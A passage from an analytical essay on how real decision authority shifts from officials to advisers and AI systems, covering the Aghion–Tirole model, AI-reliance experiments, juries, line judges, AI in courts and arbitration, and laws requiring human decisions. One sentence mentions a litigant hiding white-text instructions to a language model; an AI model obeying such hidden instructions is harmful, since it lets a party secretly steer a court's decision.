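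In the full model, the adviser also chooses how hard to work. He works harder when his manager interferes less, because more of his proposals go through, so she may check less than she could to encourage him. The figures above hold the adviser's effort fixed. That assumption probably fits software better than an ambitious subordinate, since being overruled is unlikely to reduce a program's effort.

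Aghion and Tirole also show how overwork shifts real authority to advisers. Suppose the same official has ten cases instead of one, each with its own fairly good adviser, and the burden on her depends on her total effort. She now spreads her effort over all ten, and has only a 0.06 probability of learning the answer in any one case. The advisers' share rises from 20 to 47 per cent, although she trusts them no more than before. Urgency has a similar effect, and if she trusts an adviser enough, she approves an urgent proposal without checking it. Adding superiors does not necessarily help, because each may leave the checking to the others.

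A superior may also rarely overrule her advisers because they never propose what they expect her to refuse. Aghion and Tirole suggest that looking at whom people try to win over is another way to see who has real authority. By that measure, a litigant who hides instructions to a language model in white type thinks the model matters more than the judge.

### Paying an official to decide

In the model, the office-holder's payoff depends only on results and effort, so she gains nothing from deciding in person. People who care about procedural legitimacy want her to decide in person and might reward her for it with money, promotion or esteem. Aghion and Tirole do not consider such a reward, but it is easy to add to the example.

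Suppose she receives an extra 0.3 for every case she works out herself, which adds 0.3E to her payoff. She then chooses E = 1 − αe + 0.3. With the best adviser, E rises from 0.10 to 0.40 and his share of the decisions falls from 86 to 57 per cent. Raising E back to 0.60 would take a reward of about 0.5, half what the right decision is worth to her.

The reward works only if others can observe her effort. If they see only her signature, she collects the 0.3 whether or not she studied the case, so she has no reason to work harder and E stays at 0.10. Esteem seems especially unreliable as a reward, since there is experimental evidence that people do not penalise nominal review.

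Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain why even a sensible person may rely on a machine too much. In their model, a right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working the answer out costs λ in effort. Someone who would be right with probability P_H accepts the machine's answer, which is right with probability P_AI, whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

If γ and β are both 10 and λ is 2, the last term is 0.1. A person who would be right 90 per cent of the time then accepts the answers of any machine that is right at least 80 per cent of the time, even when she knows she is the better judge, because the improvement is not worth the effort.

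They then tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. An AI suggested an answer for each picture and showed its confidence. Participants could accept the suggestion or solve the picture themselves. One group earned 6p for every right answer. Another earned 3p per right answer, plus a flat 3p bonus for each one they had solved themselves. The last group also earned 3p per right answer, but their bonus was 6p and available only when the AI's confidence was low.

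The flat bonus cut the share of suggestions that people accepted outright from 50.5 to 13.0 per cent. But the rate at which people chose to solve a picture and then submitted the AI's answer rose from 17.3 to 45.4 per cent. Accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3 to 63.2 per cent. In some of those cases, people probably reached the same answer as the AI on their own. However, participants wrote that they had chosen to "solve" pictures when they already agreed with the AI, just to collect the bonus.

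The targeted bonus worked better. Overall accuracy rose only to 65.3 per cent, but accuracy on the pictures that people usually judge better than the AI rose from 49.9 to 57.3 per cent. A court or ministry could do the same by rewarding careful review where the machine is most likely to be wrong, if the machine's stated confidence is reliable. It would still need a way to tell review from copying the machine's answer, which is harder with a judgment than with a photograph because there is often no agreed answer to check against.

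Even an official who works hard at a decision has limited control over it if her adviser chooses what she sees. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system can acquire real authority by drawing up the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep formal sign-off. A minister may spend a week comparing three budgets drafted by an AI and never consider a fourth. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) says the person who approves a recommendation must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or refer it to someone else. Without these powers, she may take the blame for something she could not control.

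In the model, every proposal still reaches the office-holder. Real offices have lost decisions by ratifying other people's choices, but also because cases stopped reaching them, their holders stood aside, or someone gave the work to another decider.

### Ratification: presidential electors

Each state appoints electors, who meet in December and cast the votes that legally decide who becomes president of the United States. Alexander Hamilton, defending this arrangement in *The Federalist* in 1788, expected electors to be well informed and to choose by weighing the candidates' merits.

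Presidential electors had little to decide while George Washington was the candidate, and by 1796 the country had political parties that expected their electors to vote for the party's candidate. That year Samuel Miles, a Federalist elector from Pennsylvania, voted for Thomas Jefferson instead of John Adams. A Federalist complained in a newspaper that he had chosen Miles "to act, not to think". The electors had lost their independence within eight years, without any amendment to the Constitution.

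American presidential electors still meet, vote and sign certificates. In *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020), the Supreme Court counted only about 180 votes cast against an elector's pledge, out of more than 23,000 electoral votes in American history. More than a third of those 180 date from 1872, when the losing candidate, Horace Greeley, died before the electors met.

The case concerned three Washington State electors who had pledged to support Hillary Clinton in 2016 but voted for Colin Powell, hoping to persuade Republican electors to abandon Donald Trump. The state fined each of them $1,000. The justices unanimously upheld the fines. The majority reasoned that the Constitution lets states attach conditions to an elector's appointment and does not protect the elector's discretion. It also relied on more than two centuries in which electors had almost always voted as expected.

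Long disuse of a power thus helped to justify punishing people who used it. Something similar could happen to an official who always approves a machine's recommendations. At first she would be free to refuse but never do so, and later a court might treat approval as her duty.

Electors deferred because voters wanted to choose the president themselves, whereas the office-holder in Aghion and Tirole's model defers because someone else knows more. Most people would call the electors' deference an improvement. Ratification can therefore give the public more control, if the decision moves to the public. Electors may still matter if a candidate dies before they vote, because the Supreme Court left open what they could do then. They would have to use a judgment that hardly any elector has exercised.

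### Bypass: American juries

In the United States, a jury's verdict has as much authority as it ever had, but few defendants now get one. In a plea bargain, a defendant admits guilt in return for a lesser charge or a lighter sentence, and no jury hears the evidence.

In the year to September 2022, about 90 per cent of federal criminal defendants pleaded guilty, just over 2 per cent went to trial, and the rest had their cases dismissed, according to the Pew Research Center. In 1962, about 15 per cent of federal defendants went to trial, according to Marc Galanter's *The Vanishing Trial* (2004). Trials also ended 11.5 per cent of federal civil cases in 1962 but only 1.8 per cent in 2002, as more cases settled or ended with a judge's ruling before trial. In the state courts, where most prosecutions take place, guilty pleas accounted for about 94 per cent of convictions, the Supreme Court noted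 in *Missouri v. Frye* (2012).

Trials are slow and expensive, and prosecutors can make them very risky for defendants. In the 1970s a Kentucky prosecutor offered to recommend five years in prison for Paul Hayes, who had forged a cheque for $88.30, if he pleaded guilty. The prosecutor warned that if Hayes refused, he would charge him as a habitual offender, which carried a mandatory life sentence. Hayes refused, a jury convicted him, and he received life. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four in *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), treating the threat as an ordinary part of plea bargaining.

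Much of the jury's authority has therefore passed to prosecutors, who choose the charges and the offer. Juries still have some indirect influence, because both sides consider what a jury would probably do when they bargain. But jurors cannot regain authority over cases settled by bargaining through more effort, and the reward of 0.3E would achieve nothing, because they never receive those cases to study.

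Accurate AI forecasts of verdicts could make trials even rarer. If the prosecution and the defence trusted the same forecast, they would have less reason to pay for a trial. But the forecasts would depend on past verdicts, and each year there would be fewer new verdicts to learn from.

### Withdrawal: the peers who stopped judging

Until the nineteenth century, any member of the House of Lords could vote on legal appeals, even if he knew no law. In practice, lay peers usually left appeals to the few members who had been judges or senior lawyers. Daniel O'Connell's case turned this habit into a firm rule.

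O'Connell led the campaign to restore Ireland's parliament. In 1844 a Dublin court convicted him of conspiracy and sentenced him to a year in prison, and he appealed to the House of Lords. Officials had left many names off the jury list. Lord Denman, one of the five law lords who heard the appeal, said that such practices would make jury trial "a delusion, a mockery, and a snare". On 4 September, three of the five voted to overturn the conviction.

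Most lay peers disliked O'Connell, and some wanted to vote. They could easily have kept him in prison. Lord Wharncliffe, a minister in the government that had prosecuted O'Connell, asked them not to vote. He argued that the House would lose its authority as a court if members without legal learning outvoted the law lords. The lay peers left the decision to the law lords, and O'Connell went free.

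The Appellate Jurisdiction Act 1876 provided salaried judges to hear appeals in the House of Lords. Parliament had not barred lay peers from voting on appeals, but when one tried to in 1883, the House ignored him. The judges remained in the Lords until 2009, when a separate Supreme Court took over.

This is the clearest case of an office giving up decisions because others could make them better. The lay peers thought an appeal had a legally correct answer, or at least that the public would expect one. They kept voting on legislation, where they saw no reason to defer to lawyers. Their restraint was also more credible because it freed an opponent. If they had stood aside only when they liked the experts' answer, they would have been using the experts to justify what they already wanted.

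A court or council could leave its decisions to a machine in the same way, without any statute. At first its members could resume deciding whenever they wanted, as the lay peers could have done in 1845, but forty years later the lay peers no longer could.

### Replacement: line judges and umpires

Professional tennis used to place up to nine line judges around a court to call balls in or out. In 2006 the leading tournaments began letting players challenge those calls with Hawk-Eye, a system that reconstructs the ball's path from several cameras. Later versions called every ball without a challenge. The Australian Open stopped using line judges in 2021, and Wimbledon did so in 2025, after 147 years. Wimbledon kept about 80 of its roughly 300 line judges as assistants.

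In *The Philosophy of Umpiring and the Introduction of Decision-Aid Technology* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished an umpire's epistemological privilege, meaning that he normally sees better than anyone else, from his ontological authority, meaning that his call settles what happened for the purposes of the game. A ball is out because the umpire has called it out. Television replays destroyed the privilege but left the authority in place, so a call still stood even when millions of viewers could see it was wrong.

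Hawk-Eye has a better view, but it is not perfect. In 2008 Collins and his colleague Robert Evans pointed out that its makers reported an average error of 3.6 millimetres, while its animations showed an exact mark on the court. When a ball landed very close to the line, the system could be wrong, and nobody watching could tell. The rules still made its answer final, which was enough to give the machine ontological authority as well as the job of measuring. Players mostly accepted this, presumably because they wanted the right answer and did not care who gave it.

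Chair umpires at Wimbledon used to be able to overrule the line judges, and they kept their title when an electronic system replaced those judges. In July 2025, an operator switched off part of the system by mistake during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game when Kartal hit a ball clearly long, and the system made no call. The rules allowed the umpire to make the call himself if he had seen the ball land. Instead, he ordered a replay of the point, and Pavlyuchenkova lost the game, though she won the match. One incident proves little, but someone who has to judge only when a machine fails gets very little practice at judging.

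Major League Baseball adopted a compromise between human umpires and full automation for the 2026 season. A human umpire still judges whether each pitch passed through the strike zone. The batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately appeal to a camera system, without help from the coaches. Each team starts a game with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right. In trials before the 2025 season, teams made about four challenges a game and won just over half of them. The league had also tested full automation in the minor leagues, where players generally preferred the challenge system.

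In baseball's challenge system, the umpire decides and a machine checks, which reverses the usual arrangement for human oversight of AI. The players affected by a call request the check, and they have a strong reason to notice a mistake. The umpire also stays in practice because he still judges every pitch. A court could do the same by letting a defendant ask a machine to review a judge's sentence.

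The compromise may not last. Tennis also began by using the machine only when a player challenged a call. Once people accepted that the machine was right when it disagreed with the line judge, it was hard to explain why the machine shouldn't make every call.

### England's attempt to cut jury trials

The government's proposal to take cases away from juries in England tested how strongly people would defend jury trials. Magistrates, most of them unpaid volunteers, already dealt with more than nine in ten criminal cases. Crown Court juries heard the most serious cases and some middling ones, such as theft, in which the defendant could insist on a jury.

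In 2025 the retired judge Sir Brian Leveson reviewed the criminal courts for the government. According to the legal reform charity JUSTICE, he recommended replacing the jury with a judge and two magistrates in cases likely to bring a sentence of three years or less, and with a judge alone in some complex cases, such as serious fraud. That December the justice secretary, David Lammy, proposed that a judge should sit alone in the three-year cases too.

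Lammy's reason for wanting to curb jury trials was delay. Nearly 81,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court by June 2026, almost a third of them for at least a year, according to The Irish Times' *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026). PoliticsHome put the backlog at about twice its pre-pandemic level. When he opened the Commons debate on 10 March, Lammy said that "the silence of waiting" now echoed through the courts (Westminster Brief, *Courts and Tribunals Bill*, 2026). Ministers also argued that some defendants chose jury trial for minor offences to game the system.

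They did not justify the plan by claiming that juries decide badly. Lammy would have found that hard to argue, because his own 2017 review of the justice system had called juries a success and found that they treated ethnic groups fairly.

Opponents made several different arguments:

- The opposition spokesman who opened the committee's scrutiny, in Westminster Brief's *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Third sitting)*, called the reforms "an unprecedented erosion of our right to trial by jury".
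- Rebel Labour MPs thought that specialist courts and a more efficient Crown Court would make the restrictions unnecessary, the Law Gazette reported.
- Other MPs feared that judge-only trials would harm defendants from ethnic minorities and poorer white households. The government promised an independent review of the effects, according to the Law Gazette.
- The Commons Justice Committee wanted better evidence that trials without juries would save time. It also doubted that the magistrates could cope with the extra work.
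- The Jury Alliance, a campaign group, described juries as a check on the state and claimed that no jury will convict anyone under an unjust law.

The campaigners' last claim is too strong. English juries convicted men for homosexual acts until Parliament changed the law in 1967. But jurors, unlike a judge sitting alone, can refuse to convict without giving reasons or fearing for their careers, as Clive Ponting's jury did.

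The committee had practical doubts about magistrates. Scottish Legal News' *Westminster’s Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials* reports that England and Wales had about 15,000 magistrates in 2025 and that the committee called the target of 21,000 by 2029 unrealistic. The government replied that it was on track, having appointed 655 between April and June 2026, compared with 384 in the same months of 2025.

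The bill passed its first big vote by 304 to 203, but the Law Gazette reported that 88 Labour MPs had no vote recorded and that the House of Lords might feel free to resist, since the plan had not been in the government's election manifesto. On 4 October 2026 a new justice secretary, Alex Norris, dropped the judge-alone plan. He said in the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) that he had "heard the strength of feeling" about it.

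He kept several other changes that will reduce the number of jury trials:

- A judge alone will be able to try technical and lengthy fraud and financial cases.
- Magistrates will be able to impose longer sentences, so they can keep more cases. JUSTICE gives the new limit as 18 or 24 months, compared with 12 now.
- The court will decide where to try a middling offence, and the defendant will no longer be able to insist on a jury.

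The government defended the fraud rule as sparing jurors the personal and financial burden of months-long trials. An official committee under Lord Roskill had already recommended replacing juries in complex fraud cases in 1986, partly because it doubted that jurors could follow the evidence. Parliament passed a law in 2003 to allow judge-only fraud trials, but no government brought it into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2012. Under the version of the new rule that MPs debated in April, one listed offence was enough to bring a case within it, even if the defendant faced other charges. The Conservative Kieran Mullan proposed requiring every charge to be on the list (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 4*, 2026).

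People defended the jury mainly against the most visible threat to it, a plan for trial by a judge alone, which is easy to understand and oppose. Rules about which court hears a theft are much duller, but they can also keep a defendant from a jury. The changes that survived are closer to the American pattern, in which the jury keeps its powers but hears fewer cases.

The Commons passed the amended bill on 13 October. According to UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026), the Lords debated it in detail on 10 and 16 November and held its report stage on 1 December. It still needed a third reading in the Lords and, if peers had changed it, the agreement of the Commons.

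The courts minister, Sarah Sackman, plans to use AI to help schedule cases. If this shortens the queue, it would weaken the main argument for doing without juries.

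## AI in courts and governments, and the laws that require a human decision

An AI system that schedules cases, like the one England's courts minister wants, leaves every judgment to a judge. Other courts and public bodies already use AI much more directly in decisions, to research the law, estimate risks, and draft rulings and regulations. Some laws are meant to keep people in charge by specifying who must decide. Others give the people affected a right to a human decision, or require a person to supervise the AI.

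### How American judges use AI

In December 2025, researchers sent a survey to 502 randomly chosen federal judges in the United States, and 112 replied. As Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 61.6 per cent of them had used AI in their judicial work, but only 22.4 per cent used it every week or every day. Their purposes included these:

| Purpose | Share of judges |
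|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other filed documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other filed documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

A figure of 1.8 per cent means two judges. None of the figures shows how often a judge corrects what the AI produces.

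Judges may also not know how much AI contributes to their work, because law clerks do much of their research and drafting. Nearly 40 per cent of the judges thought others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and a few said they did not know. One judge used no AI tools but was given findings by a spouse who did. A fifth formally prohibited AI in their chambers, a third permitted it, and about a quarter had no official policy.

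In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told a senator that an intern had used ChatGPT for one and a law clerk had used Perplexity for the other, and that both drafts had been issued before the usual checks. Both counted as rulings of the court until the judges withdrew them.

It matters whether a judge makes up her mind before or after consulting AI. Xavier Rodriguez, a Texas judge who helped to write the survey report, sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case. A judge who reads the AI's draft before forming a view is closer to ratifying it. Some uses fall in between, such as the jury instructions, summaries of a case's history and hearing questions for which judges are trying AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the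 Lead, Judges Say* (2026). If a judge asks only the questions AI suggests, she may miss an answer that would have changed her decision.

### An AI system that drafts arbitration awards

People can agree to have a private arbitrator settle their dispute instead of a court. The arbitrator's decision, called an award, binds them, and courts will enforce it. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes in which the parties submit only documents. Both parties must agree to use it. Its developers trained it on the association's past construction awards and on examples labelled by experts, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

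The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* sets out the procedure:

1. The AI summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal sources, and the parties correct the summaries.
2. It summarises the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit them. It then analyses each issue, and he can give it feedback.
3. It drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if he thinks he should, and issues it.

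The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or only signed it. The association advertises "100% Human Judgment" but gives no figure for how often its arbitrators change a draft.

By March 2026 the system had produced no awards, partly because both sides have to consent, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association's claims about speed are hard to reconcile. It puts the time saved at 20 to 25 per cent, but Bloomberg Law's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* quotes it as saying that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a saving of at least 40 per cent. Some of the saving presumably comes from the arbitrator spending less time on each case, which increases the risk that the review will be nominal.

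### Laws and regulations drafted by AI

The human decision in lawmaking is easy to identify, because a bill becomes law only after legislators vote for it. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance that stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The draft included ideas he had not asked for, such as a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a meter and free water for the household if the city missed that deadline.

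The ordinance was as valid as any other. Councillors had been able to read the text, and legislatures have long passed bills that officials or lobbyists drafted. But a drafter who adds a deadline and a penalty is making policy, which the council ratifies when it passes the text unchanged.

Other governments plan to use AI routinely to draft laws and regulations. The United Arab Emirates set up an office for AI-assisted legislation in 2025 and predicted that it would make lawmaking 70 per cent faster. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini write first drafts of regulations. The department's top lawyer reportedly told staff that he did not need perfect rules, only "good enough" ones.

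Regulations need more protection than statutes because no legislature votes on most of them. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones. An agency could use AI to draft the rule, sort the comments and write the replies, leaving an official to approve the result.

American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in an inventory updated in April 2026 (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). They classed 445 as "high-impact", meaning their output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The count includes very different systems and doesn't show how often officials override them.

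### Chinese and common-law courts

Judges in common-law countries tend to see AI as a threat to their authority, while Chinese courts use it to make judges' decisions more uniform. In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) compare Chinese courts with those of the United States, Britain and Australia, and find that they use words such as "reliability" and "transparency" for different aims. In common-law courts, a tool is reliable if it is accurate in the case at hand, which opposing lawyers test. Chinese courts care more about reliability across the whole system, which central authorities supervise. Common-law courts want transparency so that the parties can challenge a decision, whereas in China it helps supervisors see what judges are doing.

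China also formally requires a human to decide cases. In 2022 its Supreme People's Court declared that AI must never replace a judge in deciding a case, however advanced it becomes, and that judges should treat its output only as a reference. Judges in Shenzhen now use language models to help them write decisions. But the South China Morning Post reported in 2022 that judges who rejected the AI's recommendation had to explain why in writing. Such a rule makes it easier for a judge to agree with the AI than to overrule it, and gives her superiors a record of each time she overrules it.

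### What judges do with a risk score

The best evidence on how judges respond to machines comes from risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research. Most risk scores are simple. For example, the Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, adds up points for nine factors.

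In the only randomised trial in real courts, which covered 1,891 cases, judges made some decisions with the assessment's recommendation and others without it. Judges who received a recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time, but they made errors about as often as in decisions made without one, both in releasing people who reoffended and in restricting people who would not have. The 70 per cent figure overstates the tool's influence because it includes cases in which the judge would have made the same decision anyway.

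Judges evidently do not just copy a sentencing tool's score. In Virginia, one such tool lost influence over time, contrary to the fear that judges would defer to these tools more and more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign so far that judges rely on them too much.

Overruling an algorithm is useful only if the judge has information it lacks. A study of 62 judges found that some did better than the algorithm by overruling it. These judges paid more attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will reoffend or fail to appear. In Virginia, judges departed from an algorithm's advice by giving Black defendants longer sentences.

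Researchers found that the Public Safety Assessment made more mistakes than judges and was unnecessarily harsh, but judges might find it harder to improve on a better algorithm. Using data on real bail decisions, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a machine-learning system could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime.

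Judges do not reliably report how much a risk score affects them. In interviews for *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), eight judges considered counterfactual explanations of a risk score, which describe how the score would change if the facts were different. Some judges said both that they concentrated on the details of a case and that they often deferred to the score.

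Generalising from scores to language models is also risky, because a judge given a score of 4 out of 6 still has to write the judgment herself. A language model can draft a complete judgment with arguments and citations, and if she rejects it, she has to write another one.

### Rules that name the decider

Article 92 of Germany's constitution entrusts judicial power to judges, and a statute allows only Germans with the required legal training to become judges. The US Constitution sets no such qualifications for federal judges, but it guarantees their tenure and salary, which presupposes that they are people. Clauses like these would probably prevent a legislature from appointing a machine as a judge, but they do not specify how much work a human judge may delegate to one.

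In April 2026, a Quebec court considered an arbitrator's award that relied on court rulings and legal commentary that did not exist. A care provider had claimed about C$1.2 million from the public health authority. The arbitrator heard the parties for half a day and dismissed the claim because it had missed a 90-day deadline.

A Quebec court cannot annul an arbitration award for being wrong. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court accepted that even an astonishing award with a weak basis in law has to stand, but he annulled this one because the arbitrator had not really made it. He held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision (Wolters Kluwer, *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*). Invented sources were central to the award's reasoning, and by failing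 to check them the arbitrator had in effect delegated his authority. Sheehan invoked the maxim "he who decides must hear" (Sookman, 2026, *ai ethics court overturns arbitration decision*).

The case is a clear example of procedural legitimacy, since the parties are bound by an arbitrator's own mistake but not by a machine's. It also shows why such a rule is hard to enforce. False citations revealed that the arbitrator had delegated. If he had signed an accurate draft without reading it, he would have delegated just as much, and probably nobody would have known. Sheehan also accepted that an arbitrator may use AI if he checks its work. As AI improves, courts will find fewer fake citations to prove that an arbitrator did not check.

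The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), which the court opened for comment in June, would make AI "strictly subservient to human judgment" and give judicial officers exclusive authority over law, fact and justice. Judges could not excuse a bad decision by blaming the AI. They would have to take reasonable care to verify its output, unless they recorded in writing their reasons for not checking it. The reported Chinese rule instead requires judges to explain why they did not follow the AI. The Indian rule is better for keeping real authority with the judge, unless judges start giving the same stock reason each time.

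In April 2026, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat barred the use of AI in decisions, judicial reasoning, bail, sentencing and the preparation of judgments, according to LiveLaw's *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*. The ban also covers indirect use, but ThePrint reports that the policy permits using AI to research legal principles. These two rules are difficult to apply together. If an AI search finds three precedents and misses a fourth, a judge who relies on those three has let AI indirectly affect her decision.

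### Why a person should judge

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argued in June 2026 that judging is "an inherently human business" (reported in Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*). He wrote that judges need empathy with people's hopes and failings and cannot reduce their work to logic. He also predicted that people would accept defeat less readily from a machine than from a human judge, a prediction that experiments can test.

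Research on actual decisions makes judges look more mechanical than this. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) trained a separate model on each judge's decisions and found that small formulas could generally reproduce them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a bail experiment in which a rule with only two factors best fit the decisions of about three quarters of the participants. Sumption could reply that empathy matters most in the unusual cases that a formula gets wrong. But the formulas showed that some judges treated similar defendants very differently. If human discretion makes a sentence depend on which judge hears the case, it doesn't help a defendant who gets a harsher one.

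Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, argues that a court can bind people only if a human judge has written, and can defend, a justification for the particular case that the loser can contest. He thinks statistical systems can't provide one because they only find correlations, as Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) explains. This is a good objection to a bare risk score, but a weaker one to language models, which can write detailed reasons about a particular case and answer questions about them, though those reasons may not be what produced the answer. Juries are a problem for his view, as they are for Ebrahimi Afrouzi's similar objection to AI judges.

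Other lawyers appeal to dignity, arguing that a court that sentences a man by processing his data treats him as an object to be sorted, while a judge who listens to him treats him as a person. This is plausible as long as what he says can change her mind. A judge who glances at the file and signs a prepared sentence shows him no more respect than a machine would. Her own dignity also suffers, because she keeps her title but no longer does the work that earned it respect.

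### A right to a human decision

In 1978 France banned courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of his personality. The European Commission later proposed a broader right for the European Community. In 1992 it warned that a computer's result can look so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight and abdicates his responsibility.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest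 the result.

The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. To stop organisations from avoiding it by employing someone just to click "approve", European data protection authorities have advised that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA would not tell her exactly how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to give someone a contract. Had the court ruled otherwise, the woman could not have got an explanation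 from SCHUFA, which had not made the decision, or from the bank, which did not know how the score worked.

In the SCHUFA judgment, the court looked beyond the bank's formal decision to the calculation that largely settled it, which comes closer than most law to examining who has real authority. But "draws strongly" is vague. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. It is unclear whether following a score 70 per cent of the time, as the judges in the American trial did, would count as drawing strongly on it.

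Article 22 also protects only the people a decision affects, and they have to know that a machine was involved. Britain inherited the rule from the EU, but in 2025 Parliament loosened it to permit most automated decisions, as long as people can challenge them and get a human to intervene. If a citizen doesn't challenge a decision, a person may never look at her case.

### The EU's duty to supervise

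Under the EU's AI Act, systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, are high-risk, as are similar systems used in arbitration. The Act does not ban these systems, but its preamble states that final decisions must remain "a human-driven activity".

Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Courts that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

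These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards were not ready. Under the proposal, they would apply to uses such as courts no later than December 2027.

The Act also exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment, as long as they do not profile people. A tool that sorts files by date clearly qualifies, but a tool that picks out the passages a judge should read is harder to classify, because its selection may affect the result more than an open recommendation would.

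Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, examines judges' skills, motives and biases and concludes that overseeing a court's AI system is too big a job for judges alone. Courts may be tempted to give the job to the judge who uses the system because she already reviews each output, but she sees only one case at a time. She might notice that a recommendation ignores a witness, but not that the system is slightly too harsh on young defendants across ten thousand cases. Banks proposes another way of involving judges that would meet the Act's requirements and protect judicial values more reliably.

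### Deciding in someone else's name

Laws often give one person far more decisions than she could consider herself. In 1943, Britain's Court of Appeal ruled on such a case, after the government requisitioned a food factory owned by a company called Carltona. The power belonged in practice to a minister, but a civil servant had considered the matter and signed the notice. The court held that this was lawful. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to them all personally, so an official's decision is legally the minister's own, and the minister answers for it to Parliament.

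The Carltona principle has limits. In 1973 the British government interned Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician, without trial under an order signed by a junior minister. Adams twice tried to escape and was convicted for it. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions because Parliament had meant the secretary of state to consider such a serious order personally. The order was therefore invalid, whether or not the secretary of state would have made the same decision, and Adams had not been in lawful custody.

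It is doubtful whether a minister could use the Carltona principle, which lets officials decide in a minister's name, to let a machine decide. Lord Greene had in mind responsible officials whom the minister chose and answered for in Parliament, and a computer is not an official. Parliament has sometimes removed the doubt by legislating. Under the Social Security Act 1998, a computer can make a benefit decision for the secretary of state as long as one of her officers is responsible for its operation. That short clause was enough to move a large class of decisions from people to machines, and it attracted far less attention than the plan to curb jury trials.

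An Australian case shows what can happen without such a clause. In December 2014 a taxpayer named Pintarich received a letter in the name of a deputy tax commissioner. It said the tax office would accept about A$839,000, including interest, if he paid by the end of January. He paid, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest. An official had typed details into a template for computer-generated letters and not checked the text before it went out.

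In 2018 Australia's Full Federal Court held by two to one that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that nobody at the office had reached the conclusion stated in its letter. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the law's idea of a decision had to change with the way governments make decisions, and that officials should not be able to disown a letter that looked like a decision.

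In this case, requiring a human mind helped the tax office by freeing it from its own letter, though the requirement may seem to protect citizens. It could also make bad automated decisions harder to challenge, because Australian courts have a statutory power to review "decisions". If someone receives a demand that no human considered, the law has to treat it as a decision so that a court can overturn it.

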